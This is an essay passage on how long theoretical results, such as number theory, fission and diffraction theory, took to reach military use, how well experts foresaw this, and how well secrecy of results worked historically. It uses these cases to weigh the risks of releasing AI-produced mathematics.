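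Teams of specialists compared each system with the one it had replaced, listed what was new, and traced each innovation to the people who had thought of it. They counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

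In a 1967 article, Sherwin and Isenson classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, which is research intended only to extend knowledge. More than 85% of the technological events happened after people working on an application had defined the problem.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a study that reached the opposite conclusion. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. It traced events as far back as the 1850s. For ferrites, which early computers used for memory, it started with work on crystals in 1895. About 70% of all the events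 were "nonmission" research, done without special regard for any application, and all five innovations originated in such research.

Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a window of about 20 years. TRACES looked much further back. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events (research for a particular application).

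By a rough calculation, a 20-year window would have lowered the nonmission share of events in TRACES from 70% to about 53%. Out of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission, and the window would keep 21 of them. It would also keep about 19 of the other 30 if they followed the mission-oriented pattern.

The window therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but 53% is still far above anything Hindsight found. The studies also disagreed because Hindsight compared each system with its predecessor and did not count anything both relied on, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. The article *Where Does Innovation Come From?* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) adds that TRACES studied new civilian technologies, stopped counting at the moment of innovation, and let each team classify events in its own way. Each study's conclusion also suited the agency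 that paid for it.

The studies nearly agree on the length of the lag. Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem entered the development of a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, nonmission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Sherwin and Isenson said their findings did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

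Two of Hindsight's other findings bear on confining AI to abstract problems. The teams found that a much better weapon usually combined a hundred or more advances, each fairly unimportant alone, so a single decisive theorem would be unusual in this kind of engineering. They also identified four bodies of scientific work that many systems relied on, including information and filter theory, to which Wiener and Kalman contributed. Most of this work was independent of any particular weapon, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that people who knew the engineers' problems in detail had guided it. An AI given only abstract problems would lack that guidance unless the people choosing its questions knew the engineers' problems.

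### Lags across the economy

Economists have measured the lag without tracing individual inventions. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, used US data from 1949 to 1983. He counted past scientific papers by field and weighted them by the number of scientists each industry employed. The delay that best explained later productivity growth was about 20 years. This is an average over many sciences, and productivity can rise long after an idea is first used, so a state in a hurry could use a result much sooner.

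Scientists learn of each other's results much sooner than industry puts them to use. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long it took for papers to be cited by other papers. The most common lag averaged three years between universities and 3.3 years between firms. If scientists learn of a result within three years and the economy benefits after 20, most of the delay comes after they learn of it.

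Some of that later delay has nothing to do with research. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), written for the US Congress, lists taxes, patent rules, competition and the supply of capital among the factors that determine whether research leads to a successful product. It also notes that innovations often depend on decades-old results from seemingly unrelated fields.

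In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published a study of 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers that measured the distance between them in citations rather than years. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from it, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a patent by a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

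This is only weak evidence that pure mathematics usually reaches practice through other subjects. A chain of citations from a patent to a paper doesn't prove that the invention depended on the paper. Patents also omit the uses that matter most here, since an agency that breaks a cipher has good reason not to publish.

### Which delays AI could shorten

AI systems that can do research are too new to have a long record of delays between theory and use, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much they could shorten such delays.

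Suppose a result takes 20 years to reach use, with 12 years of thinking and 8 of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the total falls to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years, and faster thinking alone can't bring it below 8. By contrast, the SIDH key exchange was broken 11 years after it was invented, and finding the attack required hardly any building. If AI had made that work ten times faster, it would have taken about 13 months.

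AI may be especially good at removing delays that occur because nobody has noticed a connection. Hindsight's teams found that ideas moved from science into technology largely through personal contact, which is slow and depends heavily on chance. Kani's theorem and the design of SIDH had both been published, but the people who knew one well had little reason to think about the other. A general AI model trained on both subjects can search for such connections on request.

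Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a small sign of the new pace. They understood the result quickly, but nobody has yet found a practical use for it.

Building is harder to speed up, partly because it reveals unexpected problems. The Army began developing its Lance missile after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. But Project Hindsight found that 41% of the events behind Lance happened after development had started, as did 60% of those behind Minuteman II.

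### The results nobody remembers

The table includes only theorems that mattered or threatened to matter, so it cannot show how often theorems matter. Hindsight had the same limitation, because it studied only research that engineers were known to have used.

Lists of theoretical results that became strategically decisive leave out the many that did not. In the 1970s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians published about 200,000 theorems a year, which would add up to ten million in 50 years. Even if a hundred of those had strategic effects, many more than anyone has listed, the rate would be one in 100,000.

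Selection can also make the lags look as if they are getting shorter. Suppose that ten theorems appeared in 1900 and ten more in 2000, and that in each group five take 10 years to reach use and five take 100. By 2026, all ten theorems from 1900 have been used, with an average lag of 55 years. Only the five quick ones from 2000 have been used, so their average lag is 10 years. The average lag seems to have fallen by more than 80%, although it will be the same for both groups once all the theorems have been used.

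The table's most recent entries have this problem. The weaknesses that led to the NSA's order took months to have an effect, but other results from 2026 may go unnoticed until 2060.

### When many results arrive at once

A low rate of dangerous results is less reassuring when there are many results. OpenAI's October release reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Nobody knows what share of such results have strategic effects, but suppose for illustration that it is one in 1,000 and that the results are independent. The chance that at least one of the 372 has such effects would then be 1 − 0.999³⁷², or about 31%. For 4,000 results it would be about 98%.

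If one in 100,000 results had a strategic effect, a set of 372 would have only a 0.4% chance of including one that did. It would take about 69,000 results, or 186 releases of 372, to make at least one more likely than not. Ulam's estimate implies that human mathematicians might produce that many theorems in a few months, but most of those theorems are much less ambitious than the problems OpenAI chose.

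Results are not independent. A new method for one lattice problem may solve ten others, so dangerous results could arrive in clusters with long gaps between them. For the same average rate, clustering makes any given release less likely to contain a dangerous result, but a release that does contain one would tend to contain several.

A few months without incident after a release are weak evidence that it was harmless. Given the lags in the table, it would take decades to be sure that nothing strategic had come of the 372 results. If nothing ever did, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 125 such results become strategically important.

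### What a delay is worth

Defenders of secret messages need enough time to replace their encryption, plus however long the last messages sent under the old system must stay secret. A US agency might send a cable under the old encryption in 2034, a year before the final deadline for replacing it, that must stay secret for 20 years. The cable would be safe only if no enemy had a large quantum computer before 2054, so full protection would require a lag of 60 years from Shor's discovery in 1994. Defenders lost much of the time they had, because NIST did not call for replacements until more than 20 years after the discovery.

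A delay between theory and use helps defenders most when the threat is public, what is still needed to apply the theory is large and visible, and they start early. Quantum computers fit this description fairly well because outsiders can follow their progress.

When an enemy discovers an attack in secret, the delay before it becomes practical benefits the enemy instead of the defenders, who get no warning until they hear of it. If an intelligence agency finds an attack and needs two years to make it practical, defenders who first learn of it a year after that have had no warning.

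A long lag can also be of no help to anyone, even when everything is public. SIKE's designers got no protection from the 25 years after Kani's theorem, because nobody knew there was a threat to prepare for.

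## How much was foreseen

SIKE's designers overlooked an already published result in a mathematics journal that threatened their scheme. More famous experts have also misjudged what theory would lead to, though a few people have predicted it surprisingly well.

A forecaster might know that a field will matter, which of its results will matter, or when they will matter. Somebody in 1930 could have guessed that nuclear physics would lead to a weapon without foreseeing fission or expecting the weapon as early as 1945. People who review the abstract problems given to an AI would need to know which results will matter, because a warning about a whole field also covers its thousands of harmless theorems.

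### Hardy on number theory

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics as an art and took comfort in its remoteness from the war. He wrote that nobody had yet discovered "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. Skovsmose, in *Hardy’s deep sigh*, calls this view the "thesis of innocence".

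The passage began as an article that a Cambridge student magazine printed in January 1940, four months into the Second World War. *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019) contains both versions, with notes by Alan Cain. In the article, Hardy also named quantum mechanics. He dropped it from that sentence in the book but still counted it among the useless subjects elsewhere.

Hardy did not think all mathematics was harmless. He distinguished "real" mathematics, which he valued for its beauty, from "trivial" mathematics, which included school algebra and much of what engineers learn at university. He said gunnery experts and aircraft designers could not work without the trivial kind. He also gave a warning about the real kind: "Time may change all this." Nobody had foreseen that physicists would need matrices and groups, and he thought other advanced work might become useful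 just as unexpectedly.

Later writers often leave out these qualifications. Cain collects twenty quotations that he thinks misrepresent Hardy, including several in which Hardy supposedly boasts that his work is useless. In fact Hardy wrote that no mathematician would regret an honorable use for number theory. Cain concludes that Hardy was wrong only about how likely military uses were and how soon they would come.

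Even that is a little harsh for number theory. Cocks found his encryption method 33 years after Hardy's book, and the US military's first public-key telephone came about a decade later, so "many years" is a fair description. Someone who predicted every January from 1641 onward that number theory would have no military use that year would have been right almost every time for more than three centuries, but could not have told from that record when the predictions would start to fail.

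Hardy's claim about relativity also holds up fairly well, since physicists could have reached the bomb without Einstein's equation. Quantum mechanics was his worst example. Physicists were already using it to study the nucleus, and Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum two months after the article appeared.

Hardy's broader claim, that real mathematics has no effects on war, was doubtful even in 1940. Polish codebreakers had been using a theorem about permutations against Enigma since 1933 and had told the British about their work in 1939. The work was secret, so Hardy never had the chance to consider it, though he might have replied that a theorem for university students was trivial by his definition. Experts without access to secrets judge a field only by its public uses, and military uses are often the last to become public.

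Hardy also misjudged one of his own results. He wrote that no discovery of his was likely to make the least difference to the comfort of the world. But in 1908 he had sent the journal *Science* a short letter on what is now called the Hardy–Weinberg law, a basic principle of genetics. Suppose 10% of the copies of a gene in a population are of a rare kind. If people pair at random, 1% of the next generation will have two rare copies (0.1 × 0.1) and 18% will have one (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and these shares will then stay the same. Hardy called this a very simple point, and the mathematics was too easy to interest him, but geneticists needed it. According to Cain, he may never have learned how famous it became.

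Two of Hardy's friends, the philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist C. P. Snow, thought his draft made too much of the harm that science did in war. Judging by Hardy's summary of their comments, neither questioned his forecast.

### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. The next day's *Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), an article in *Nature*, called this a timely warning. It began by saying that physics had changed almost completely since the association last met in Leicester, 26 years earlier.

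*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends Rutherford's remark as reasonable in context. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at nuclei, and nearly all the protons missed. If each hit released 20 times the energy of the proton that caused it, but only one proton in a million hit, the experimenters would get back 20 units of energy for every million they put in.

That defense covers only part of what he said. A biography of Rutherford quotes him as doubting that any method was ever likely to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. Edward Teller, who later worked on nuclear weapons, told Web of Stories he had heard Rutherford attack the idea for twenty minutes or more. Teller was paraphrasing from memory many years later and was unsure of the order of events, but he described more than a passing comment about protons.

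The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford saw the danger clearly and deliberately played it down, hoping to postpone a terrible weapon. This is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said the same things in public whether he was hiding such a fear or did not have it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford foresaw more than Hardy did, but his foresight could not have helped anyone who relied on his public statements.

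Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London. He had never worked in nuclear physics, but he had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the reaction would keep going without anyone firing more particles from outside.

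Szilard told this story more than 25 years later, and the date of the event is uncertain. He connected it with the Leicester meeting, while BBC's *A Point of View* (2013) places it in early October. He may have improved the details in hindsight, but his patent applications show that he had the idea of a neutron chain reaction by spring 1934.

### The wrong element

Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because published atomic masses suggested that its nucleus could break up and release energy. He urged Patrick Blackett, a physicist in London, to get a large quantity and test it. Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard's suspicion rested on a published mass for helium that later turned out to be wrong, and the beryllium nucleus is in fact stable.

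One of Szilard's 1934 patent applications also named uranium and thorium as elements of the kind he needed. But most of it described reactions that would not have worked, so a physicist reading it then could reasonably have put it aside.

Szilard next proposed testing all 92 known elements one by one, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The survey would have included uranium, but it might still have missed fission. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium that same year without realizing they had split it.

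After several years and another false lead, the metal indium, Szilard gave up. He had assigned a patent on the process to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and on December 21, 1938, he wrote to ask that it be withdrawn because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin that same month. When Szilard heard the news in January, he saw at once what it might mean and sent a telegram to keep the patent alive.

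Szilard's political forecasts were much better timed. He could follow the approach of war in the news, but he needed an experiment to find out which nucleus would split. In 1933 he took a nearly empty train from Berlin to Vienna. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis questioned everyone at the border. Around 1935 he told a friend that he would move to New York one year before the war. He arrived in January 1938, 20 months before the war began.

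### Fermi's 10% and Bohr's factory

Even after the discovery of fission, leading physicists disagreed about what to expect. Early in 1939 Szilard sent word to Fermi, by then at Columbia University, that fission might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction and a bomb. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he said there was only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it might kill them.

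Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Experiments at Columbia that March found the neutrons. One outcome cannot show that 10% was a bad estimate. Rabi's objection would have been just as good if the experiments had found nothing, because the estimate covered only how likely a chain reaction was, and the need for precautions also depended on how bad the consequences would be.

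Niels Bohr had good reason to doubt that a bomb was practical, because the rare form of uranium he had linked to fission was extremely hard to separate. In 1939 he said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory.

The size of the Manhattan Project showed that Bohr was nearly right about how much work a bomb would take. He did not foresee that a government at war would pay for it, but a physicist had no special ability to predict that. He also spoke before Frisch and Peierls calculated how little of the rare form of uranium a bomb might need.

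### Ufimtsev and stealth aircraft

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied diffraction, the way waves bend and scatter at the edges of objects. His 1962 book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, gave a better way to calculate how radio waves scatter. Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects, so a good enough theory lets engineers estimate how visible a design will be to radar before they build it.

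The Soviet authorities cleared the book for open publication, and in 1971 the US Air Force produced an unclassified English translation. In April 1975 Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at the aircraft maker Lockheed, brought the theory to Ben Rich, who ran the company's secret development group, the Skunk Works. In his memoir, quoted in Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016), Rich called it the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for aircraft that radar can hardly detect. Rich remembered the paper as nine years old, and The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* repeats his date of 1966. The book dates from 1962, so the theory took about 13 years to reach him.

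The usual story is that Soviet reviewers let the book through because they saw no military value in it. A contributor to *Soviet Origins of Stealth?*, a discussion on an aviation forum, says instead that the authorities published it openly because Ufimtsev was working out the best shapes for radio antennas. An unsourced forum post is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since theories of scattering are useful for antennas as well as for radar targets. If it is true, the reviewers judged the book correctly for the use its author had in mind and missed a different one.

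Only the reviewers' records could show which version is right. Either way, American officials did not obviously do better. They had the translation for about four years before Rich heard of the theory, and they offered it to the public.

### Theories that disappointed

Experts have also expected too much of theory. For a time, Szilard thought beryllium was the material that would release atomic energy. If the British government had believed him in 1934, it might have bought up beryllium and ignored uranium. Wiener's predictor impressed the officials who saw it in 1942, but the Army never used it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was a landmark in computer science, but it is not known to have broken any cipher in use.

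Such failed predictions are probably far more common than the record suggests, because few historians would look for the origins of a weapon that never existed. Szilard's beryllium scheme is well known only because he was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible.

False alarms are a serious problem when dangerous results are rare. Suppose one result in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer flags 90% of dangerous results and 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 results, the reviewer will wrongly flag about 50, so fewer than 2% of the alarms will be real. People who have to act on the alarms may soon ignore them. Blackett's reply to Szilard was shortsighted in hindsight, but a physicist who encouraged every fantastic idea would have wasted a great deal of money.

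### Who could see what

| Forecaster | Saw that the field mattered? | Saw which result? | Judged the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy on number theory, 1940 | No, but he allowed for surprises | No | Well: it took more than 30 years |
| Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | Not in public | No | Badly: the first sustained chain reaction came nine years later |
| Szilard, 1933 to 1938 | Yes | The chain reaction, but not the element | Badly: he gave up in the month of the discovery |
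| Bohr on the bomb, 1939 | Yes | Yes, the role of the rare form of uranium | Badly: he thought the effort too great, and it took six years |
| Soviet reviewers on diffraction, about 1962 | Apparently not | No | No known forecast |
| Overholser, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Well: he saw an immediate use |

Some people could see that a field would matter without being leaders in it. Wells was a novelist, and Szilard was new to nuclear physics. Being new may have helped Szilard, because he was asking what people could do with the nucleus, while Rutherford said his own interest was purely scientific. But foreseeing that the field would matter did not help Szilard decide what to test first.

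The people who recognized an important result usually had a problem it could solve. Overholser worked on radar, and Cocks had just heard Patterson's question. Kani, who was counting curves in 1997, had no cipher to apply his theorem to. Authors are therefore often poor judges of how their own work could be used, and so are reviewers who know only the same subject. A reviewer with Overholser's job might have stopped Ufimtsev's book, but would have been no better than anyone else at spotting a danger to ciphers.

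Timing was hardest to judge while a necessary discovery was still missing, and much easier once the remaining work was mostly engineering. In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee correctly predicted that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. A few months later, the German army correctly judged that its own program would not produce one in time. Shor's algorithm is an intermediate case. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that it threatens RSA, but they still disagree about when a large enough quantum computer will exist.

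None of this makes it easy to choose an adviser. A government that wanted an opinion on atomic energy in 1933 would naturally have asked Rutherford. It had no reason to consult Leo Szilard, an unemployed refugee who had never worked in nuclear physics, and he would soon have recommended buying beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

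## Whether keeping results secret has worked

Even if reviewers can't tell in advance which abstract problems are dangerous, the people running an AI could read its answers before releasing them and withhold the dangerous ones. Scientists and governments have often tried this with human research. Secrecy usually delayed others by months or years, but they almost always found the same result eventually.

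### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard tried to restrict nuclear research before anyone knew how to make a chain reaction work. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a patent as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his ideas. Patents normally make inventions public, so Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

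Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's idea of secrecy. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent to make money. They also believed that secrecy would damage science by preventing open criticism. Szilard predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

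The discovery of fission gave him another chance. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that fission might release neutrons and make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing about it, and said he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile, Enrico Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish first. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

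By then Szilard and Fermi had found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority vote, and he asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French announcement, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission.

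The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Journals would record the date they received each paper but postpone printing it, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

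Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also thought a bomb was many years away, needed to be the first to publish to raise money for work on nuclear power, and doubted that every laboratory would respect a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that an American journal had already printed.

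The French doubts about the pact were reasonable. Even if each of ten laboratories had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would was about 35%. The Columbia papers appeared in April. On April 22 the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and two days later the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. He might have written even without these papers, since reports of fission had been in print since January.

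### The voluntary system of 1940

American physicists did stop publishing a year later. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to review papers of possible military interest before American journals printed them. According to Smyth, editors sent fission papers they were unsure about to Breit, who consulted a small group and told the editors whether to publish. The system was voluntary, and Smyth judged it very successful, although war work soon left physicists with little to submit.

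The system had two advantages over Szilard's plan. Europe was at war, and a few editors could stop nearly all the important American papers, so the organizers did not have to persuade every laboratory. Authors also eventually got credit for their work. The Berkeley papers on the discovery of plutonium, written in 1941, came out in 1946. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor, John Tate, may have had only general advice that much could now be disclosed when he had to decide whether to print them.

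Withholding papers did not stop others from having the same ideas. Louis Turner held back his May 1940 prediction about plutonium at Szilard's request, but that July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed something similar in Germany. Weart's list of unpublished discoveries includes the idea that a nuclear reactor could sustain itself, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all had this idea between June 1939 and February 1940.

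One American secret may have made a real difference. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon was a suitable material for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists made their own measurement, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If they had seen the American figure, they would probably have checked their own. But the German program was also short of money and official support, so nobody can say how much the secret delayed it.

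### Flerov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

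His reasoning was sound because fission had been the most exciting subject in physics, and so many competitors were unlikely to have lost interest at once. He could no longer follow the work in the journals, but he could infer from the lack of papers that governments considered it important.

The letter was probably not what started the Soviet program. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile, says the army recalled Flerov in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941, and they later supplied much more than anyone could have learned from reading journals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test and far sooner than General Groves had expected.

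### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with a law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) calls the category new and sweeping.

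Most classified government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The Act made no exception for people who worked something out for themselves, so read literally, it could apply to a physicist who made a discovery at home without ever having seen a government document.

Some physicists thought such secrecy was futile. According to Wellerstein, nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to make that point soon after the war, and it quickly became a test of how freely Americans could discuss nuclear matters.

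The best-known legal test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had written it using unclassified sources and interviews. In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He thought the order would seriously infringe the freedom of the press if it was mistaken, but that wrongly refusing it could contribute to nuclear war.

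While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can enforce the law against people who have had no access to secrets.

The government delayed the article by about six months. Its lawsuit also made a little-known magazine famous and indicated that the article was at least partly right. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. But no country is known to have built a weapon with the article's help, and doing so would still have required factories and nuclear material.

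### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener tried to withhold his own work from the military. In 1946 a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of his wartime paper on prediction, for work on guided missiles. Wiener published his refusal in *The Atlantic* in January 1947. Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* reports that he also canceled a talk at a symposium on computing machines because the military was paying for it, and that the cancellation made national news.

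Wiener's refusal did not keep the paper from anyone. Wiener (1947) pointed out in the letter that the paper belonged to a government organization and that the researcher was free to ask for it there. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honorable but said that even Wiener recognized its limited usefulness. Two years later, anyone could buy the theory as a book.

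Wiener could withhold his future help more effectively than work he had already published, because nobody else could supply that help. He said he did not intend to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of militarists. Similarly, a company that runs an AI can't take back a theorem it has released, but it can refuse to let the system help anybody apply it.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

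No law like the Atomic Energy Act covered cryptography in the 1970s, so officials who wanted to keep results secret had to use laws written for other purposes. The NSA regarded the technique that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976 as classified, and GCHQ's mathematicians had found it a few years earlier, but Diffie and Hellman had found it without access to secrets.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting papers at its upcoming cryptography symposium might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead. Professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back the speakers legally, and the government did nothing.

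The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, citing the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The letter brought the research more attention. The committee notes that reporters obtained copies and wrote about Meyer's connection with the agency.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

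These orders failed because the inventors objected publicly. More than 4,000 other secrecy orders were in force at the time, and few caused public disputes. The system worked much better for defense contractors, who expected secrecy, than for professors, who build their careers on publishing.

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 it reviewed proposals that Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman had sent to the National Science Foundation, and concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that they ask the NSA for support instead. The foundation funded both men anyway, but required Adleman to report any results that might need to be classified and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

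### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They did not ask for clearance to see the evidence, and they rejected compulsory review partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, cuts or delays and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly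 to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the system. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. That could easily happen in a voluntary system, because the author might not realize the paper's importance or might not want to take part.

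Wallerstein thought the system would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. At that rate, the field would have needed more than seven years to publish as many papers as the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026.

The agency had a better case for secrecy than the clumsy threats of 1977 suggest. In 1982 it was designing equipment it expected to stay in use until 2030, and some equipment from soon after the Second World War was still in service. A published attack could have made such equipment unsafe long before anyone could replace it. But Wallerstein also notes that businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

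Voluntary review did not stop public research, which grew quickly in the 1980s. The government had more success with export controls on encryption products, which it largely relaxed only in 2000. Those controls limited what companies could sell, but students anywhere could still read the mathematics.

### A secret that lasted 16 years

Secrecy lasted much longer with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered a powerful general way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the method publicly in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had known about it and kept it secret.

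This is close to an ideal use of secrecy. The few people who knew about the attack protected the most important civilian cipher against it, and the public benefited without knowing why. The United States also kept an advantage over other countries' cryptographers for years.

The secrecy protected users of DES but left users of other ciphers exposed to anyone who found the attack independently. FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese company published in 1987, turned out to be very vulnerable to it. Because nobody would explain the design of DES, many cryptographers also suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it.

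| Result kept secret | Found | Somebody else had it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's prediction about plutonium | May 1940 | July 1940 (a similar idea) | 2 months |
| GCHQ's version of RSA | Late 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years |
| How to build an atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years, despite spies |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | Up to 16 years |

Historians don't know about secrets that nobody has rediscovered or leaked, so the table leaves them out and probably makes secrecy look less successful than it is. The dates for rediscovery may also be too late, since another country's agency could have found an attack earlier and said nothing.

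Whether a few years of secrecy are enough depends on what people do in that time. Secrecy about the atomic bomb could only delay a second country from building one, because nobody had a defense against it. In cryptography, users can replace a weak system before an attacker learns how to break it. Once they have, keeping the method of attack secret matters much less, although it still protects old messages that someone has recorded.

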